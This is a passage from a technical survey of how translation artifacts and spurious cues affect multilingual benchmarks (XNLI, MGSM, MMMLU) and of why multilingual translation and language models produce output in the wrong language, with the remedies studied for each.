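XNLI's translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately. For example, every word of the English hypothesis "The doctor bought a car" occurs in the premise "The doctor bought a small car". One translator might write "El médico compró un coche pequeño" for the premise, and another "El doctor adquirió un automóvil" for the hypothesis. Both translations are good and the premise still entails the hypothesis, but the two sentences now share only "el" and "un". A model with word-overlap bias would therefore be less likely to predict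 entailment.

To test whether this mismatch lowers scores, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, made the training data resemble the translated test set. They machine-translated MultiNLI's English training examples into Spanish or Finnish, again treating premises and hypotheses separately. They also translated the results back into English to produce paraphrases. Each sentence kept the same translation wherever it recurred, so no version had more distinct sentences than the original. The table shows average accuracy over XNLI's 15 languages.

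| Training data | RoBERTa, translate-test | XLM-R, translate-test | XLM-R, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 77.7% | 77.9% | 81.0% |
| English, back-translated through Spanish | 81.7% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| English, back-translated through Finnish | 82.3% | 81.3% | 83.2% |
| Machine-translated Spanish | – | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Machine-translated Finnish | – | 80.5% | 83.4% |

XLM-R did better on XNLI after training on data translated into Finnish than after training on the original English, even though XNLI has no Finnish test. On XNLI's Spanish test, training in Spanish was only 0.4 points better than training in Finnish. The benefit of translate-train therefore came almost entirely from training on translated text, rather than from learning the task in the language of the test, as researchers had assumed.

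To check that the effect depends on translation, Artetxe and colleagues built a test set of 2,490 examples that native speakers wrote in Spanish. On this set, XLM-R scored between 80.8% and 81.4% with all five kinds of training data, so translated training data gave no clear benefit. On a professional English translation of the same examples, back-translated training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 78.7% to 80.5%.

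These results give a rough estimate of how much of XLM-R's lower XNLI score in Spanish comes from translation. Let *t* be the accuracy lost through translation and *l* the accuracy lost by moving from English to Spanish. After ordinary English training, XLM-R scored 90.5% on XNLI's original English and 85.5% on its Spanish translation, so *t* + *l* = 5.0. On the examples written in Spanish, it scored 81.0% in the original Spanish and 77.5% in the professional English translation, so *t* − *l* = 3.5. Translation therefore lowered accuracy by about 4.3 points and the change of language by only about 0.8. This assumes that translation lowers accuracy equally in both directions. Translation's share of the loss could also be very different for Swahili or Urdu, which have far less text on the web than Spanish.

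### Which cue changed?

The errors are consistent with the loss of word overlap. The three labels are equally common in every language, but XLM-R trained on original English predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English pairs and only 27.0% of the pairs in other languages. Artetxe and colleagues then added a constant to each label's score so that the predictions matched the true label proportions in each language. This raised XLM-R's zero-shot accuracy from 81.0% to 82.4% and RoBERTa's translate-test accuracy from 77.7% to 80.6%, about 60% of the best gain from translated training data. The adjustment used the label proportions in the test data, so it isn't a fair way to improve a score, but it suggests that much of the lost accuracy came from predicting entailment too rarely rather than from failing to understand the sentences.

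The researchers also ran the models on English stress tests, each of which targets one ability or shortcut.

| Stress test | RoBERTa, original English training | RoBERTa, back-translated through Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 64.9% | 80.6% |
| Negation words | 59.1% | 67.8% |
| Antonyms | 72.9% | 56.6% |
| Numerical reasoning | 65.7% | 57.2% |

Back-translation made overlap a less reliable sign of entailment in the training data, so the model relied on it less. The drop on antonyms probably has a related cause. In the Spanish example, "coche" and "automóvil" both mean "car", and a model trained on many such pairs learns that changing a word often doesn't change the meaning. But "The doctor bought a large car" contradicts "The doctor bought a small car", though only one word differs. XNLI's average score rose even though training on translations made the model worse at detecting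 real differences in meaning.

In question answering, the effect depended on whether questions and paragraphs were translated together. For XQuAD, translators worked on each paragraph together with its questions, which should keep the wording consistent. XLM-R's average F1 there changed little, from 79.0 to at most 79.5. On MLQA, translated training data gave a small but consistent improvement under translate-test, where a machine translated questions and paragraphs separately.

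*Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes a benchmark whose developers translated questions and answers separately, which left grammatical inconsistencies in languages such as Ukrainian. If only one option in a multiple-choice question fits the question's grammar, a model could choose it without knowing the answer.

### Machine translation compared with professional translation

A machine-translated test set can be easier or harder than one translated by people. Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020) introduced *XTREME*, a benchmark of nine tasks in 40 languages. They translated the English test examples of XNLI and XQuAD by machine and compared mBERT's scores on them with its scores on the professional translations. On the machine translations, mBERT's accuracy on XNLI was 2.4 points higher and its F1 on XQuAD was 3.0 points lower.

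One possible explanation is that a translation system tends to translate a word the same way each time, so it preserves more of the overlap between premise and hypothesis than two human translators would. In question answering, the exact wording of the answer matters, so translation errors may do more harm. Artetxe and colleagues also found that XLM-R scored a point higher on the machine translation of their Spanish examples than on the professional translation. A more accurate translation therefore doesn't necessarily give a higher score, and no single correction would work for both tasks.

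### Can developers remove the traces of translation?

Even a good translation differs from text originally written in the same language. Translators tend to follow the word order and vocabulary of the source, and to use more explicit and more standard constructions. Linguists call the resulting features translationese. Church (2025), in *Comparable Corpora*, recalls that in the 1990s the lexicographer Sue Atkins rejected translated parliamentary debates as a source for dictionaries because she found their language unnatural. The loss of overlap in XNLI is a separate problem because it comes from inconsistency between two translations, each of which may read well.

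Dutta Chowdhury, Jalota and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Debiasing Translation Artifacts*, tried to remove translationese from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences inside a model. A simple linear classifier using mBERT's sentence embeddings could tell translated from original sentences in English, German and Spanish with 79 to 86% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. If *h* is a sentence's embedding and *w* is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the method replaces *h* with

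*h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

This removes everything the classifier used. The researchers then trained a new classifier on what remained, removed its direction too, and repeated the process until a linear classifier could do no better than chance.

To measure the effect on NLI, they translated a tenth of SNLI's training examples into German and back, again translating premises and hypotheses separately. With sentence embeddings, a model trained and tested on the original English scored 65.6%. Training on back-translated text lowered accuracy on the original test to 63.5%, and removing translationese raised it to 64.9%, recovering two-thirds of the loss. When the test sentences were also back-translated, removal raised accuracy from 58.4% to 60.1%, recovering only about a quarter of the loss. With word embeddings, removal improved accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points.

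Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that translationese includes features a linear classifier can't detect. Another likely reason is that the method edits one sentence or word at a time. If translating the premise and hypothesis separately has changed "car" to "automobile" only in the hypothesis, removing translationese from each sentence will not make the two match again.

### Do English cues raise scores in Chinese?

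So far, translation has lowered scores by weakening a cue. Some researchers worry about the opposite effect, that traces of English help models that know English best, so translated benchmarks make them look better than they are. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tested this with Chinese translations of English benchmarks. They divide the effect of translation into two parts:

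score on translated Chinese − score on natural Chinese = effect of English cues + effect of translation errors

English cues should raise the score and translation errors should lower it. Nobody can measure the difference directly, because no natural Chinese version of the same questions exists. Lin and colleagues therefore tried four indirect methods, mostly on 228 questions from MMMLU, OpenAI's translation of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They studied nine models, including three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini) and three that their developers had optimised for Chinese (DeepSeek-chat, Qwen-max and GLM-4.5).

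First, they translated the Chinese questions back into English. The OpenAI models were on average 2.2 points less accurate on these than on the English originals, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 4.4. Without GPT-5.4-mini, which often failed to give a readable answer, the drop was 1.5 points and no longer significant. Translation errors could also explain the drop.

In the second method, a language model rated how visible the English cues were in 30 questions. These ratings could provide little evidence because GPT-4o's result was the same before and after back-translation for 25 of the 26 questions with complete ratings.

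Third, they compared MMMLU, which is translated, with 545 questions from INCLUDE, which takes its questions from local exams. The OpenAI models scored about the same on both, but DeepSeek-chat scored 7.8 points lower on MMMLU and Qwen-max 12.5 points lower. GLM-4.5 scored higher on MMMLU. Because the two benchmarks contain different questions, DeepSeek-chat and Qwen-max may simply have learned more about Chinese exams.

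The fourth method kept the content fixed. DeepSeek-chat rewrote 119 translated questions in more natural Chinese, with instructions to preserve the meaning, difficulty, correct answer and order of the options. GPT-4o checked the rewrites, and two people checked 50 of them. One rewrite was unanswerable because it had lost the list of statements the question asked about. Lin and colleagues tested six models on both versions, but left GLM-4.5 out of the main results because only 34% of its answers to the rewritten questions were readable. The table shows how much accuracy changed after rewriting, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper gives them.

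| Questions | All rewrites | The 46 rewrites that both people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.5 (−1.7 to 7.1) | +0.9 (−4.2 to 6.8) |
| "High residue": all OpenAI models right in English, at least one wrong in Chinese | +10.3 | +12.5 (0.0 to 28.1) |
| "Low residue": all OpenAI models right in both languages | −1.5 | −2.3 (−6.2 to 0.8) |

Lin and colleagues take the difference between the last two rows as a sign that questions with more traces of English are more fragile. But they chose the questions by whether models had answered them correctly, not by how much English was visible in the Chinese. The OpenAI models started at 100% on the low-residue questions, so any change in their answers could only lower the score. On the high-residue questions, at least one of them had started with a wrong answer. A model with low confidence that happened to answer wrongly the first time may well answer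 correctly the second time, even if the rewrite is no more natural. The pattern could therefore appear even if translation had no effect.

Accuracy rose slightly on average when the questions were rewritten in natural Chinese, but it should have fallen if English cues had been raising scores. Lin and colleagues cite the XNLI study as showing that models exploit cues introduced by translation, although its main finding was that translation weakened a cue and lowered scores.

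An earlier version of the experiment suggested that rewriting affected the OpenAI and Chinese models differently, partly because a mistake printed the option labels twice in the rewritten questions, as in "A. A." After the correction, the difference between the groups was −0.1 points, with an interval of −5.3 to 5.8. The rewritten text may not be a good stand-in for natural Chinese either. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that text from language models itself resembles translationese, especially in languages other than English.

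### Wrong translations and misread numbers

A gap in scores between languages can also come from mistakes in the test. MGSM contains 250 arithmetic problems from GSM8K that professionals translated into ten languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found that even strong models did much worse on it in French than in English, which is surprising for a language with so much training text. They traced most of the gap to two causes.

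Mistranslation can change the correct answer to a benchmark problem. In one English problem, a glass costs $5, but every second glass costs 60% of that price. In the German translation, the discount applies to every *additional* glass. Four glasses therefore cost $16 in English (5 + 3 + 5 + 3) but $14 in German (5 + 3 + 3 + 3), so a model that solves the German problem correctly is marked wrong. Another German translation changes the question from how many girls are *not* in the girl scouts to how many are.

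The other cause was the program that read the models' answers. It treated a full stop as a decimal point, so it read the French "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. It also failed to match Bengali numerals to the expected answers. The researchers corrected the questions and the program separately and then together.

| Model and language | Original test | New program only | Corrected questions only | Both | Gap to English, before → after |
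|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 98.4% | 17.6 → 1.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Japanese | 92.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 5.6 → −0.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% | 44.0% | 91.2% | 53.2 → 8.8 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6% | 76.8% | 79.6% | 81.2% | 22.0 → 18.4 points |

Peter and colleagues conclude that the gap effectively disappears for the strongest models. However, their method of correcting the questions favours this result. When most strong models failed a question, the researchers retranslated it with Gemini 2.5 Pro and checked whether the models could now solve it. If not, they repeated the process or reworded the English original. This removes mistranslations, but it could also remove correct translations that were hard for the models. They changed 22 of the English questions, including one whose stated answer was wrong.

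The original MGSM contains mistakes, and the new program alone closed more than half of GPT-5's gap in French without changing any questions. The original is therefore poor evidence that strong models fail to transfer arithmetic. The near-perfect scores on the corrected version are weaker evidence that transfer is complete. Bajpai and colleagues, who used this version to compare models over time, consider it nearly solved as a test of transfer, but GPT-OSS 20B still had a large gap in Swahili after both corrections.

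### Benchmarks written in each language

Writing a benchmark separately in each language avoids translation, lets developers ask about local matters, and can change the cues. For the question-answering benchmark TyDi QA, annotators wrote questions in each language without seeing the answers. Its questions and passages therefore have about a third as much word overlap as those in XQuAD, according to Hu and colleagues. But native text has its own shortcuts, such as the link between word overlap and entailment in the Chinese dataset OCNLI.

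Writing separate questions for each language also makes it hard to compare a model's scores across languages. A model that scores 80% on Estonian exams and 70% on Lithuanian ones may know less Lithuanian, or the Lithuanian exams may be harder. Translated tests avoid this problem in principle, although translation can change how difficult a question is.

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a translated benchmark can at least predict which models will do well on a native one. They compared 29 models on machine-translated MMLU and native benchmarks in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. Strong models tend to do well on everything, so the researchers first predicted each native score from the model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. They then measured how much more of the variation adding the translated MMLU score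 explained.

| Native benchmark | Agreement between rankings (Kendall's τ) | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 12.8% |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4% |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4.1% |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.9% |
| SwedishFacts (Swedish people and events) | 0.51 | 3.5%, not significant |

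A τ of 0.89 means that about 94% of model pairs are in the same order on both tests, while 0.51 means about 76%. Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated benchmark is a better substitute when it covers the same subjects as the native one. The rankings support this for SwedishFacts, but that was also the only benchmark without answer options, so the format may be responsible. The last column is less clear because translated MMLU explained more extra variation for SwedishFacts than for the Estonian exams, where model size and reading ability already explained 95% of the variation, but the SwedishFacts estimate was too uncertain to be significant. High agreement between rankings also doesn't rule out a shortcut that works on both tests.

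Artetxe and colleagues recommend starting with a language other than English and translating into English and the rest, or translating whole documents to keep the wording consistent. A benchmark with questions originally written in several languages, each translated into all the others, would let researchers estimate separately how much translation and a change of language lower performance, as in the calculation for Spanish, while still including questions about local matters.

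## Why do multilingual models produce text in the wrong language?

A model that writes text can answer in the wrong language, unlike a classifier, which only outputs labels. For example, a translation system asked to turn a French sentence into Chinese may return fluent English, which may even be an accurate translation of the French. Output in a language other than the one requested is called an off-target translation.

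### One model, many languages

A translation model has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which uses the encoder's output to write the translation one token at a time. A multilingual model uses the same encoder and decoder for every language, so developers specify the output language with a tag, a special token that stands for German, for example, at the start of the source sentence or of the translation. Changing the tag should change the language of the output without changing its meaning.

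Most collections of translated text are English-centric, meaning they pair English with each of the other languages. Six languages, including English, give 30 translation directions, and English-centric data cover ten of them. The other 20, such as French to Chinese, are zero-shot directions, meaning the model has trained on both languages but never on that pair. With 50 languages, including English, only 98 of the 2,450 directions have training data.

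In such data, every sentence that isn't English has an English translation. The model is meant to learn to write in the language of the tag, but it could instead learn to write English whenever the source isn't English and follow the tag otherwise. Both rules choose the same language for every training example and every i.i.d. test example. They differ only in the zero-shot directions, where the second rule always produces English.

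### How much the source language gives away

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations*, measured this correlation as the mutual information between the source language *i* and the output language *z*:

I(*i*; *z*) = H(*z*) − H(*z* | *i*)

H(*z*) is the uncertainty about the output language, in bits, and H(*z* | *i*) is the uncertainty that remains once the source language is known.

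Suppose the training data contain French–English and German–English translations in both directions, all four equally common. Half of the outputs are English, a quarter French and a quarter German, so

H(*z*) = ½ × log₂ 2 + ¼ × log₂ 4 + ¼ × log₂ 4 = 1.5 bits.

If the source is French or German, the output is always English. If the source is English, the output is equally likely to be French or German, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The source is English half the time, so H(*z* | *i*) is 0.5 bits, and the source language provides 1.0 of the 1.5 bits, while the tag provides all 1.5.

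The tag is therefore the better cue, and a model needs it when the source is English. But when the source is French, the tag always indicates English, so it adds no information beyond the source itself. Training never penalises a model for ignoring the tag in those cases.

The two rules produce the same outputs on the training data, so mutual information can't distinguish them there. It can distinguish them when the test covers all nine combinations of three source languages and three tags, including French with a French tag. The figures below assume that the shortcut model writes English for every French or German sentence and uses the tagged language for every English sentence.

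| Information about the output language | Training data | Model using the tag, all nine combinations | Shortcut model, all nine combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the source language | 1.0 bit | 0 bits | 0.46 bits |
| From the tag | 1.5 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.37 bits |

Gu and colleagues trained several versions of a translation model on English, French, Spanish and German text from the European Parliament, with different settings such as batch size and starting weights. Nearly all versions did equally well in the directions with training data, but their zero-shot results varied widely, and one failed completely. In a run with large batches, I(*i*; *z*) rose during training as the zero-shot BLEU score fell. BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference.

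The inverse relation between BLEU and I(*i*; *z*) comes partly from how they are defined. An English translation shares almost no words with a Chinese reference, so its BLEU score is close to zero however good it is, and English output also raises I(*i*; *z*). The result is good evidence that output in the wrong language lowered the scores. Showing that the pairing of languages in the data caused the wrong-language output would require changing that pairing.

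### Changing the centric language

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Shortcut Learning in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, built six datasets from six languages. Each dataset paired a different central language with the other five, using a million sentence pairs for each pairing. They trained two models on each dataset, one from scratch and one starting from mBART50, a model pretrained on text in many languages. The table shows how often the models wrote in the wrong language in the zero-shot directions.

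| Centric language | Off-target, trained from scratch | Off-target, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| English | 36.2% | 94.8% |
| German | 8.1% | 95.4% |
| French | 6.8% | 33.6% |
| Romanian | 23.6% | 72.6% |
| Japanese | 23.5% | 49.7% |
| Chinese | 4.3% | 21.3% |

In all twelve cases, nearly all the off-target output was in the centric language. When the centric language was Romanian, the models wrote Romanian by mistake, so the failure can't come from anything special about English. *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) also found that 77% of off-target translations were in English, the centric language of its data. The other 23% must have another source. *LCS* (2024) lists noisy data among the proposed causes, and in one widely used collection, 5.8% of the training translations are actually in the source language.

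It is less clear why the rates differ so much between centric languages. A different script doesn't explain it, since Chinese had the lowest rates and Japanese had fairly high ones. Some of the spread may be chance, since Gu and colleagues found that zero-shot translation is sensitive to the training settings.

When English was the centric language, pretraining raised BLEU from 37.4 to 38.1 in the translation directions with training data but lowered it from 15.5 to 2.9 in the zero-shot directions. A developer who tested only the directions with training data would have preferred the pretrained model.

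Wang and colleagues then changed the tag on French sentences and recorded the output language of the English-centric models.

| Tag | mBART50 before translation training | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, then trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | French 100% | English 100% | English 100% |
| French | French 100% | French 97%, English 3% | English 100% |
| German | French 100% | German 60%, English 40% | English 100% |
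| English | French 100% | English 100% | English 100% |

The tag had no effect on French sentences for the pretrained model. The model trained from scratch used both cues, but usually followed the tag when the two conflicted. The row without a tag is weaker evidence than it looks, because half of all training outputs are English, and a model with no information about the target language might write English for that reason alone.

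### Why the shortcut appears late

The model trained from scratch on English-centric data learned the intended cue first, whereas most explanations of shortcut learning start from the idea that gradient descent picks up the easy cue first. After 400 training steps, it almost always wrote in the right language in the translation directions with training data. In the zero-shot directions, its off-target rate fell to 20.1% by step 600. The rate later rose, fluctuated after step 20,000 and ended at about 36%, while BLEU in the directions with training data kept improving.

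At step 600 the model couldn't translate. When Wang and colleagues gave it a French sentence and a Chinese tag, it repeated one Chinese character. It had connected the tag with Chinese before it could make use of the French. The late onset may occur because the decoder can use the tag from the start, but can use the source language as a cue only once it has learned to draw on the encoder's output. Gu and colleagues similarly describe the rise in I(*i*; *z*) as a side effect of learning to translate, and found that the rise tends to be larger under conditions that make translation easier to learn.

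Once both cues are available, the training data doesn't favour the tag for French sources, so the model can drift between the two rules without changing its loss. The northern lights sentence fits this account. At step 10,000 the translation began in Chinese and switched to English partway through, at step 50,000 it was all Chinese, and at step 100,000 it was all English.

The pretrained model reached the shortcut much sooner. mBART50 had learned to restore damaged sentences, so its output was always in the language of its input, and at step 100 it still copied the French. Wang and colleagues argue that copying and the English shortcut both ignore the tag, which would make it easy for the model to move from one to the other. In the example, however, the model wrote Chinese, as the tag required, from step 300 to step 500. Around step 600 it produced only tags, and from step 700 it wrote English.

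Developers usually save a model at intervals during training and keep the version that does best on validation data. If those data cover only the translation directions seen in training, this method will favour late versions that have learned the shortcut. Gu and colleagues therefore add a second score, from a separate language model, for how well the zero-shot output reads as text in the requested language.

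### Making the tag matter again

Each of the main remedies makes the tag more informative than the source for at least part of training. Of Gu and colleagues' remedies, pretraining the decoder alone takes the least compute. For the first 20,000 steps, they replace the encoder's output with zeros, so the decoder has to learn from the tag which language to write. This pretraining had the opposite effect to mBART50's, presumably because mBART50's input revealed the output language.

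Their second remedy is back-translation, which uses machine translation to create the missing training data. To get Spanish–French pairs, for example, the developer takes real English–French pairs and either translates the English side into Spanish or has the zero-shot model translate the French side into Spanish. The table compares average BLEU in the zero-shot directions. The parliamentary text covers four European languages, the talks cover five, and the United Nations documents cover English, Arabic, Russian and Chinese.

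| Method | European Parliament | Talks | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.4 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| Decoder pretraining | 32.6 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| Back-translation by the zero-shot model | 33.4 | 24.3 | 37.1 |
| Translating twice, through English (better of two systems) | 31.5 | 22.3 | 37.6 |
| Real training data for every pair | 34.4 | 24.8 | 36.8 |

Decoder pretraining needs no extra data and barely reduced quality in the directions with training data, but on the United Nations documents it scored 7 points lower than translation through English. Back-translation performed almost as well as training on real data for every pair. However, the amount of synthetic data it needs grows with the square of the number of languages, so a developer with 50 languages would have to create data for 2,352 directions, and the synthetic text can be only as good as the model that produces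 it. Translating through English avoids the shortcut without new training, but took about twice as long per sentence.

Wang and colleagues' own remedy is to finish training without the examples that teach the shortcut. The model trains on all the data for the first 90,000 steps, then only on translations *out of* the centric language for the last 10,000. In the earlier example, this leaves English to French and English to German, so only the tag, not the source, indicates the output language.

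Averaged over the six datasets, this lowered the off-target rate from 13.9% to 1.2% for models trained from scratch and from 59.3% to 2.3% for pretrained ones. Zero-shot BLEU rose from 21.0 to 25.2 and from 11.2 to 25.3, respectively. In the directions with training data, BLEU fell by about half a point, mostly in translation into the centric language. This small loss shows that the models still wrote the centric language when the tag specified it. They therefore didn't achieve the low off-target rates merely by learning never to write that language, which doesn't occur as an output in the last phase.

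The remedy is fragile for pretrained models. When the researchers kept even 0.1% of the translations into English in the last phase, the off-target rate hardly improved. The shortcut probably remained in the network, and resuming ordinary training might well bring it back. On a noisier dataset with 50 languages, the pretrained model was still off-target 13.4% of the time after the full remedy.

Moving the language tag can reduce off-target output nearly as much. Wang and colleagues' standard set-up gives the encoder a tag for the source language and the decoder a tag for the target. When they instead gave only the encoder a tag, for the target language, the off-target rate fell from 36.8% to 1.8% in training from scratch on the English-centric data, but only from 95.6% to 38.0% with pretraining. *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation* (2022) also treats this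 placement as a strong baseline. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the missing source tag, but this can't be the whole reason, because a model can still recognise the source language from its words.

The clearest evidence for Wang and colleagues' account comes from datasets with two centric languages. If French sentences have translations in both English and German, the model needs the language tag to choose between them. With these datasets, the off-target rate in the remaining zero-shot directions was at most 0.4%, with or without pretraining. They consider this remedy impractical because few languages have enough translated text to pair with a second centric language.

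### Summaries in the wrong language

Models also produce text in the wrong language in tasks that have no language tag. In *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, Li and Murray (2023) fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual text model, on English examples and tested it in other languages. Given Chinese instructions to summarise, it often wrote a relevant summary in English.

They explain this by how similarly the model represents a sentence and its translation, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers that represent them. Fine-tuning on English made these representations more alike. This helps a classifier. If "I am happy" and "Je suis content" have the same representation, a model that learns to label the first "positive" will also label the second correctly. But a model that writes text must choose each next word from its vocabulary, and the right word depends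 on the language. If the representations were identical, the model would continue the French text with the same English word it would use to continue the English text.

Li and Murray distinguish tasks by *label overlap*, the share of translated sentence pairs with the same correct output. It is 100% for judging paraphrases and 0.13% for summaries, where the few matches are mostly numbers and names. Across languages, similarity between representations had rank correlations with performance of 0.89 and 0.91 on two classification tasks. On three writing tasks, the correlations were negative but much weaker, between −0.33 and −0.39, so similarity accounts for only a small part of the differences in performance on those tasks.

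Li and Murray's remedy is to fine-tune on two languages while keeping the total number of examples the same. Replacing some of the English examples with Chinese ones improved summaries in 13 of 15 other languages. The choice of second language matters. For writing titles in French, English alone scored 25.3 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, compared with 27.4 for English and Chinese and 22.3 for English and German. Li and Murray suggest that a second language whose script and word order differ from English does more to keep the representations of different languages apart.

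Part of the gain has a simpler explanation. When every training summary is in English, the rule "always write English" fits the data, so the model has nothing to learn about choosing a language. Adding Chinese summaries of Chinese texts breaks that rule, and the model has to use the language of the source. That language is the core feature in this task, although it was the spurious one in translation. This explanation doesn't account for the poor results with German, where similarity may matter more.

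Similarity can also help choose between saved versions of a model. For Chinese summaries, the version with the least similar representations scored 26.5, compared with 22.4 for the version that did best on English validation data and 28.3 for the one that did best on Chinese validation data. Choosing by similarity requires some translated sentences but no Chinese summaries.

### Language confusion in large language models

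Users usually expect a language model to reply in the language of their question. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tests how often models reply in the expected language, across 15 languages. The prompts are either written in the target language or written in English with a request for a reply in another language. A response passes if an automatic detector finds every line in the right language. The researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command R+.

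| Model | Question in the target language | Korean questions only | English prompt requesting another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3% | 0.0% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0% | 0.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0% | 100.0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Command R+ | 99.2% | 100.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 100.0% | 92.4% |

The improvement from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 came within a few months, but complex requests remained harder than simple ones. When English prompts asked for a response in another language, GPT-4o passed 97.4% of the time on one set of simple prompts and 82.1% of the time on a set of complex ones. Prompt length didn't explain the difference.

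*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) calculates that a chatbot with 2 billion queries a day and a 98% pass rate would reply in the wrong language more than 40 million times daily. This assumes that real queries resemble the benchmark's and that the language detector is always correct. Nearly all the strong models scored lowest in Indonesian, possibly because the detector misclassifies some Indonesian text as Malay, a closely related language.

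### Is it the same shortcut?

Wang and colleagues attribute off-target output in large language models to the dominance of English in their training data, and they count it as shortcut learning too. For the Llama models there is good evidence that training on English is responsible, though the correlation is different. On six languages, the pretrained Llama 3 70B passed 94.7% of the time, while its instruction-tuned version passed 12.1% of the time. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good replies. If nearly all of these are in English, the rules "reply in English" and "reply in the language of the request" fit them equally well. As with Li and Murray's summariser, the language of the request predicts nothing because it never varies.

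Marchisio and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the base version of Command R. On questions in the target language, fine-tuning on English examples alone lowered its pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%, while a mixture with 10% of examples in other languages raised it to 98.3%. Recent models are still vulnerable to further training in English. According to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), safety training on English alone reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's language consistency by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model stayed close to 100%.

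Language models also show a different pattern of errors from English-centric translation systems, which handle English to German well but fail on French to German. *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (2023) reports that LLaMA-2-13B did reasonably well when translating into English but often produced the wrong language when translating out of it. Writing the prompt in the target language or adding a few solved examples largely corrected this. *Building Accurate Translation-Tailored LLMs with Language Aware Instruction Tuning* (2024) attributes the problem to a weak ability to follow the instruction that names the translation direction.

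The wording of the prompt can change how often a model produces the wrong language, and the effect is hard to predict. In *Towards Boosting Many-to-Many Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024), switching from one prompt format to another lowered the share of translations in the wrong language from 5.94% to 0.11% for a 7-billion-parameter model, but raised it from 2.33% to 16.58% for a 13-billion-parameter model.

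The wrong language is not always English. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) placed an irrelevant sentence in another language before factual questions. After a Hindi sentence, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 58% of its answers in the Hindi script. For 148 of these answers, the model had answered the same question correctly without the extra sentence, and 120 of the 148 were still correct in meaning. The other four models tested more often declined to answer. A preference for English can't explain the switch to Hindi. The model seems to have used any language in the prompt as a cue for the language of its reply, and that cue would usually be right when a prompt contains only one language. English in the prompt can have a similar effect. *LinguaMap* (2026) finds that it makes Qwen-3-32B switch away from Spanish and Hindi, although the model's accuracy on the task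 holds up fairly well.

Some switches into the wrong language are due more to chance in sampling than to a learned rule. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random from the most likely ones. Marchisio and colleagues examined nine points at which Command R switched from Chinese into English and found that the model was unusually uncertain there, with an average entropy of 1.23 compared with 0.36 elsewhere. A higher sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and raising it from 0 to 1 lowered the share of responses without stray English words from 97.2% to 86.5%.

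Always choosing the most likely token does not fully prevent the problem. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports that at the points where Qwen3-8B switched to the wrong language, the wrong-language token was the model's first choice 56.74% of the time. A token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time, so the model could nearly always have continued correctly. The paper proposes blocking tokens from unwanted languages.

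*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) traced the error inside Llama3-8B by converting each layer's activations into predicted tokens. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers whether or not the reply came out in the right language. The target language overtook English in the last few layers only in replies that came out in the right language.

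They also tested how much depends on the first wrong token by replacing it with the token that a multilingually tuned version of Llama3-8B would have chosen, then letting the original model continue. The pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, just over half of the way to the tuned version's 96.8%. Much of the failure therefore comes from one wrong token, which the rest of the reply then follows. The original model has the ability it needs but underuses it, as did the networks that gave the bird too little weight on Waterbirds.

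This is why small interventions can work. *Focusing on Language* (2025) switched off 1 to 5% of the attention heads most associated with English in Mistral-7B. Attention heads pass information between positions in the text. The model then wrote all its summaries in the right language, on samples of 100 texts in each of five languages. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) adds a vector for the wanted language to the model's activations, and reports less language confusion across 18 languages with little loss in task performance. Further training is another option, but *TLPO* (2026) warns that penalising a whole reply for a few foreign words may also suppress what was right in it, so it trains on individual tokens.

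### When the other language works better

Reasoning models often write their reasoning in English, whatever language the user requests. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 30 English problems and asked it to reason in other languages. The model never used Chinese, Spanish, French or Arabic when asked to, and used Russian 4.2% of the time.

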